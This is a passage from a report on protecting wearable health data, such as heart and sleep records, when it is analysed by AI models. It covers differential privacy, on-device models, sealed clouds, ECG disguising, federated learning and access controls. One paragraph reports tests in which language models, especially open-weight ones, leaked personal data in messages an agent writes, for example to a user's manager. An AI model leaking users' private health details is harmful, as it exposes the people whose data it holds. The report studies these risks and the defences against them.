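At ε = 5, predictions of stress were nearly as good as before, but the link between sleep and stress shrank by about two-thirds, and at ε = 1 it reversed. The results don't improve steadily as ε rises, so chance probably has a large effect on each synthetic file. A researcher with only one file can't tell how far its findings are from the truth.

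The team also tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular record had gone into the synthetic data. At ε = 10, the attack did little or no better than guessing. But the team tested only eight records and didn't try more sophisticated attacks.

The paper doesn't specify whether ε applies to one weekly row or to all of a student's data. If it applies to one row, the guarantee for a student with ten rows weakens to ε = 50.

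Even a strong privacy guarantee doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns. If the published data shows that short sleepers tend to be stressed, an employer can infer that a woman who sleeps little is probably stressed, even if her data wasn't included.

### Running the model on the user's own device

If a model runs on a user's phone, it can answer questions about their data without sending a copy to anyone. The main drawback is that a model small enough for a phone may give worse answers.

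*HealthSLM-Bench* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The eight tasks included estimating stress, anxiety and calories burned from wearable data. Without extra training, the small models' stress estimates were off by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.64 for a group of older, mostly larger models. Their calorie estimates were off by 143, compared with 48 for the older group, but extra training cut the small models' error to about 8.

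These results make small models look better than they probably are. The larger models in the comparison, such as GPT-4, are long out of date. On activity, anxiety and sleep quality, some of the small models gave only the most common answers. On an iPhone 15 Pro Max, the faster of two small models answered in 1.8 seconds but used more than 5 of the phone's 8 gigabytes of memory.

More recently, Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues tested an even smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on iPhones and iPads (*On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction*, 2026). It estimated stress in under half a second, with an average error of 0.51 points, compared with 0.50 for the best conventional methods. All the data came from 16 people.

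Small models do much worse when they have to look up data and calculate an answer. *HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with access to a database of wearable records and checked their answers against the correct figures. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got no questions right, and one with 8 billion got 47% right. Two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters reached 91%, close to the 94% of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which runs on Google's servers. Gemini 3.5 Flash is far from the best model of late 2026, so the gap between these two models and the leading assistants may be wider.

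The two best local models need a powerful home computer, and Liu and colleagues timed them on a data-centre chip. To save computing power, their system runs the language model only when a simple statistical rule flags something unusual in the data. Compared with running the model on a fixed schedule, this cut the text it processed by a factor of 49 to 121.

A language model on a phone can also read raw waveforms, without the data leaving the device. In *PocketTSLM*, Rosenblatt, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) converted short stretches of ECG and brain-wave recordings into embeddings and fed them to a language model on an iPhone. The embeddings took up about a twelfth of the space that the same readings would need as text. The model identified the sleep stage correctly in 17 of 20 brain-wave recordings, though 20 recordings are too few to measure its accuracy.

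Local processing protects much less if the ring's maker already stores the record on its own servers. It also doesn't stop the model from leaking data in the messages it writes. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, open-weight models leaked far more often than commercial ones, so an agent that writes to a user's manager could reveal more if it ran locally on an open-weight model. The team's broker is aimed most directly at leakage, because it withholds figures from the model.

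### Sealed cloud processing

A phone can send harder questions to a sealed cloud, a group of servers designed so that even their operator can't read the data. One of these servers first sends the phone a signed statement identifying the software it is running, a step called attestation. If the phone confirms that the software is approved, it encrypts the question so that only a server running that software can read it.

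Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system whose servers may use personal data only to answer the request and must not keep a copy afterwards, even in logs. Apple also requires that technical controls enforce these limits, that staff have no special access while the system runs, that attackers can't target a particular user, and that outside researchers can check the software.

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run on Google Cloud servers with Nvidia chips. Apple keeps control of the software and, for the most sensitive components, requires proof from at least two independent suppliers. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

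Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, sends requests through relays run by other companies to hide where the requests came from (The Hacker News, 2025). The security firm NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through these relays could identify a user under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users would make the pattern hard to detect.

Users must still trust several parties. Chip makers hold keys that the protection depends on, and InfoQ (2025) reports an objection that they could share access willingly or be forced to. Few users can inspect the software themselves, so most depend on outside experts. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of selected parts of Google's system, which is useful evidence but does not prove that the whole system is secure.

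Deleting everything after each answer also works poorly for an assistant with a memory. The user's history would have to stay on her phone, or in storage that only she can unlock, and the phone would have to send the relevant parts with each question. The security firm Trail of Bits adds in *PCC* (2024) that a company can keep a promise to retain nothing when a model answers questions, but not when the company trains a model on the data. A sealed cloud also doesn't limit what the model infers or includes in its answer.

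### Disguising the heartbeat

Some researchers try to alter a waveform so that it no longer identifies the person but remains medically useful. Adding random noise is a crude way to do this. In the "Slice it up" experiment, noise disrupted matching but also weakened stress detection. A trained model can alter the waveform more selectively.

In *REAN*, Ki, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a model that alters ECGs to hide whose they are, using recordings from 186 people. The model changes each 8-second stretch by at most 8% of the signal's range. They trained it to keep a heart-rhythm classifier accurate while making three other classifiers wrong about the person's identity, sex and age. Recognition of identity fell from 96% to zero, while the AUROC for heart rhythm stayed above 0.99. Ordinary random noise cut recognition to 6%, but also lowered the AUROC to 0.62.

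Then the team let the attacker retrain on disguised recordings:

| Share of disguised recordings in the attacker's training data | Identity correct | Sex correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 14% |
| 20% | 59% | 61% |
| 50% | 73% | 82% |
| 100% | 89% | 94% |

The first row suggests that the disguise misleads the classifier without removing the information about sex. If that information were gone, the classifier would be right about half the time. It was right only 14% of the time, so an attacker could reverse every answer and be right 86% of the time. The model also changes identical signals in the same way, so one person's disguised heartbeats can still resemble one another.

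To retrain, the attacker needs disguised recordings labeled with names, which anyone with the disguising software could make by running named recordings through it. The 89% figure may overstate the danger for records made months apart, because the training and test segments came from the same people's recordings in the same databases. But it is still strong evidence against treating the disguised data as anonymous.

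Protections for other signals also need tougher tests. For phone motion sensors, *Privacy on the Fly* (2025) raised the equal error rate from about 8% to between 42% and 46%, close to the 50% expected from chance. *C-AAE* (2025), which presents a method for movement data, found that an earlier method of disguising the data became less effective when the attacker switched to a different type of classifier. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026), a review of similar methods for video, found that only a few papers test their defences against attackers who adapt to them.

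There appears to be no comparable published test of a method that disguises PPG (optical pulse) signals while preserving heart rate, against an attacker who retrains on the disguised signals. A simpler option for an assistant that needs only heart rate is to calculate it on the device and never send the waveform.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's recordings in one place. A server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains it on the user's own data and sends back the changed model, but not the raw data. The server then averages the changes.

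The changes can still reveal personal patterns because each device calculates them from one person's data. A very simple model might contain a single number, an estimate of the user's heart rate. The server sends out 60, and each device moves the estimate halfway towards its user's average. If a woman's phone returns 63, the server can work out that her average is 66. Real models have millions of numbers or more, which makes the calculation much harder but doesn't remove the risk.

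*Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (Malcolm, Uribe and Yamagami, 2025) tested whether people could be identified from trained models that turn electrical signals from forearm muscles into cursor movements. When each of 14 people had a separately trained model, a classifier identified the owner from the model's numbers every time. In a simulation of federated learning, the classifier never identified the owner, and cursor control also improved.

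A live study with 16 people was less encouraging. Federated learning made the models 25 to 33 percentage points harder to identify than separate training did, but cursor control became much worse. Only one person could take part at a time, so the server had no group of changes to average. The identification test also compared versions of a model from the same short session, so its perfect score doesn't show that someone could recognise a user's model months later.

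Developers can encrypt many users' changes to the model so that the server can read only their total, or add noise to guarantee differential privacy. Without differential privacy, the finished model might still reveal whose data it was trained on.

### Controlled access or open release?

Researchers can publish a dataset for anyone to download, or make people apply for access. Open release lets more people check and reuse the data, including students and small teams without institutional support. But nobody can recall the downloaded copies if a new attack appears. With controlled access, the data holder can vet applicants, record what they do and withdraw their access.

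A signed promise not to identify anyone is the weakest control. Nebeker and colleagues point out that penalties under US National Institutes of Health policy are mostly limited to funding and don't apply to people outside the agency's oversight. In other cases, someone would have to notice the breach and take legal action. A secure workspace gives better protection because researchers analyse the data there without downloading it, which makes the data harder to compare with named records held elsewhere.

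The two approaches can be combined. A university could publish synthetic data for teaching and for developing analyses, then let approved researchers run the final analysis on the real records. That last step matters because synthetic data can weaken real relationships, as it did with the link between sleep and stress in the Vermont students' data.

### The protections compared

| Protection | Threats it reduces | Main cost | Quality of evidence |
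| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages instead of waveforms | Identification by pulse shape; inference only slightly | Can't detect irregular rhythms | Large studies of inference; small ones of identification |
| Shifted dates or lower sampling rates | Identification, to a limited extent | Less use for seasonal research or pulse analysis | Calculations and small studies with mixed results |
| Differential privacy | Identification from published data, including membership inference | Distorted findings; weak guarantees for long records | Mathematical proof of the guarantee; one small test of usefulness on ring data |
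| Processing on the user's device | Identification and inference by outside companies | Weaker answers, or an expensive computer | Several tests, mostly on small public datasets |
| Sealed cloud | Identification and inference by the operator | Trust in chip makers and auditors; no lasting memory on the server | Company documents and partial outside reviews |
| Disguised waveforms | Identification, mainly by attackers who haven't retrained | Some distortion of the signal | One ECG study of 186 people, in which retraining recovered most identities |
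| Federated learning | Identification and inference from a central store of training data | Worse performance in live use | One study of muscle signals, with 14 and 16 people |
| Controlled access | Identification by outsiders | Delays and fewer users | Mostly argument, with little measurement |
| Broker between the data and the model | Leakage; inference from data it withholds | Some questions go unanswered | One study by its developers, using synthetic people for the leak tests |
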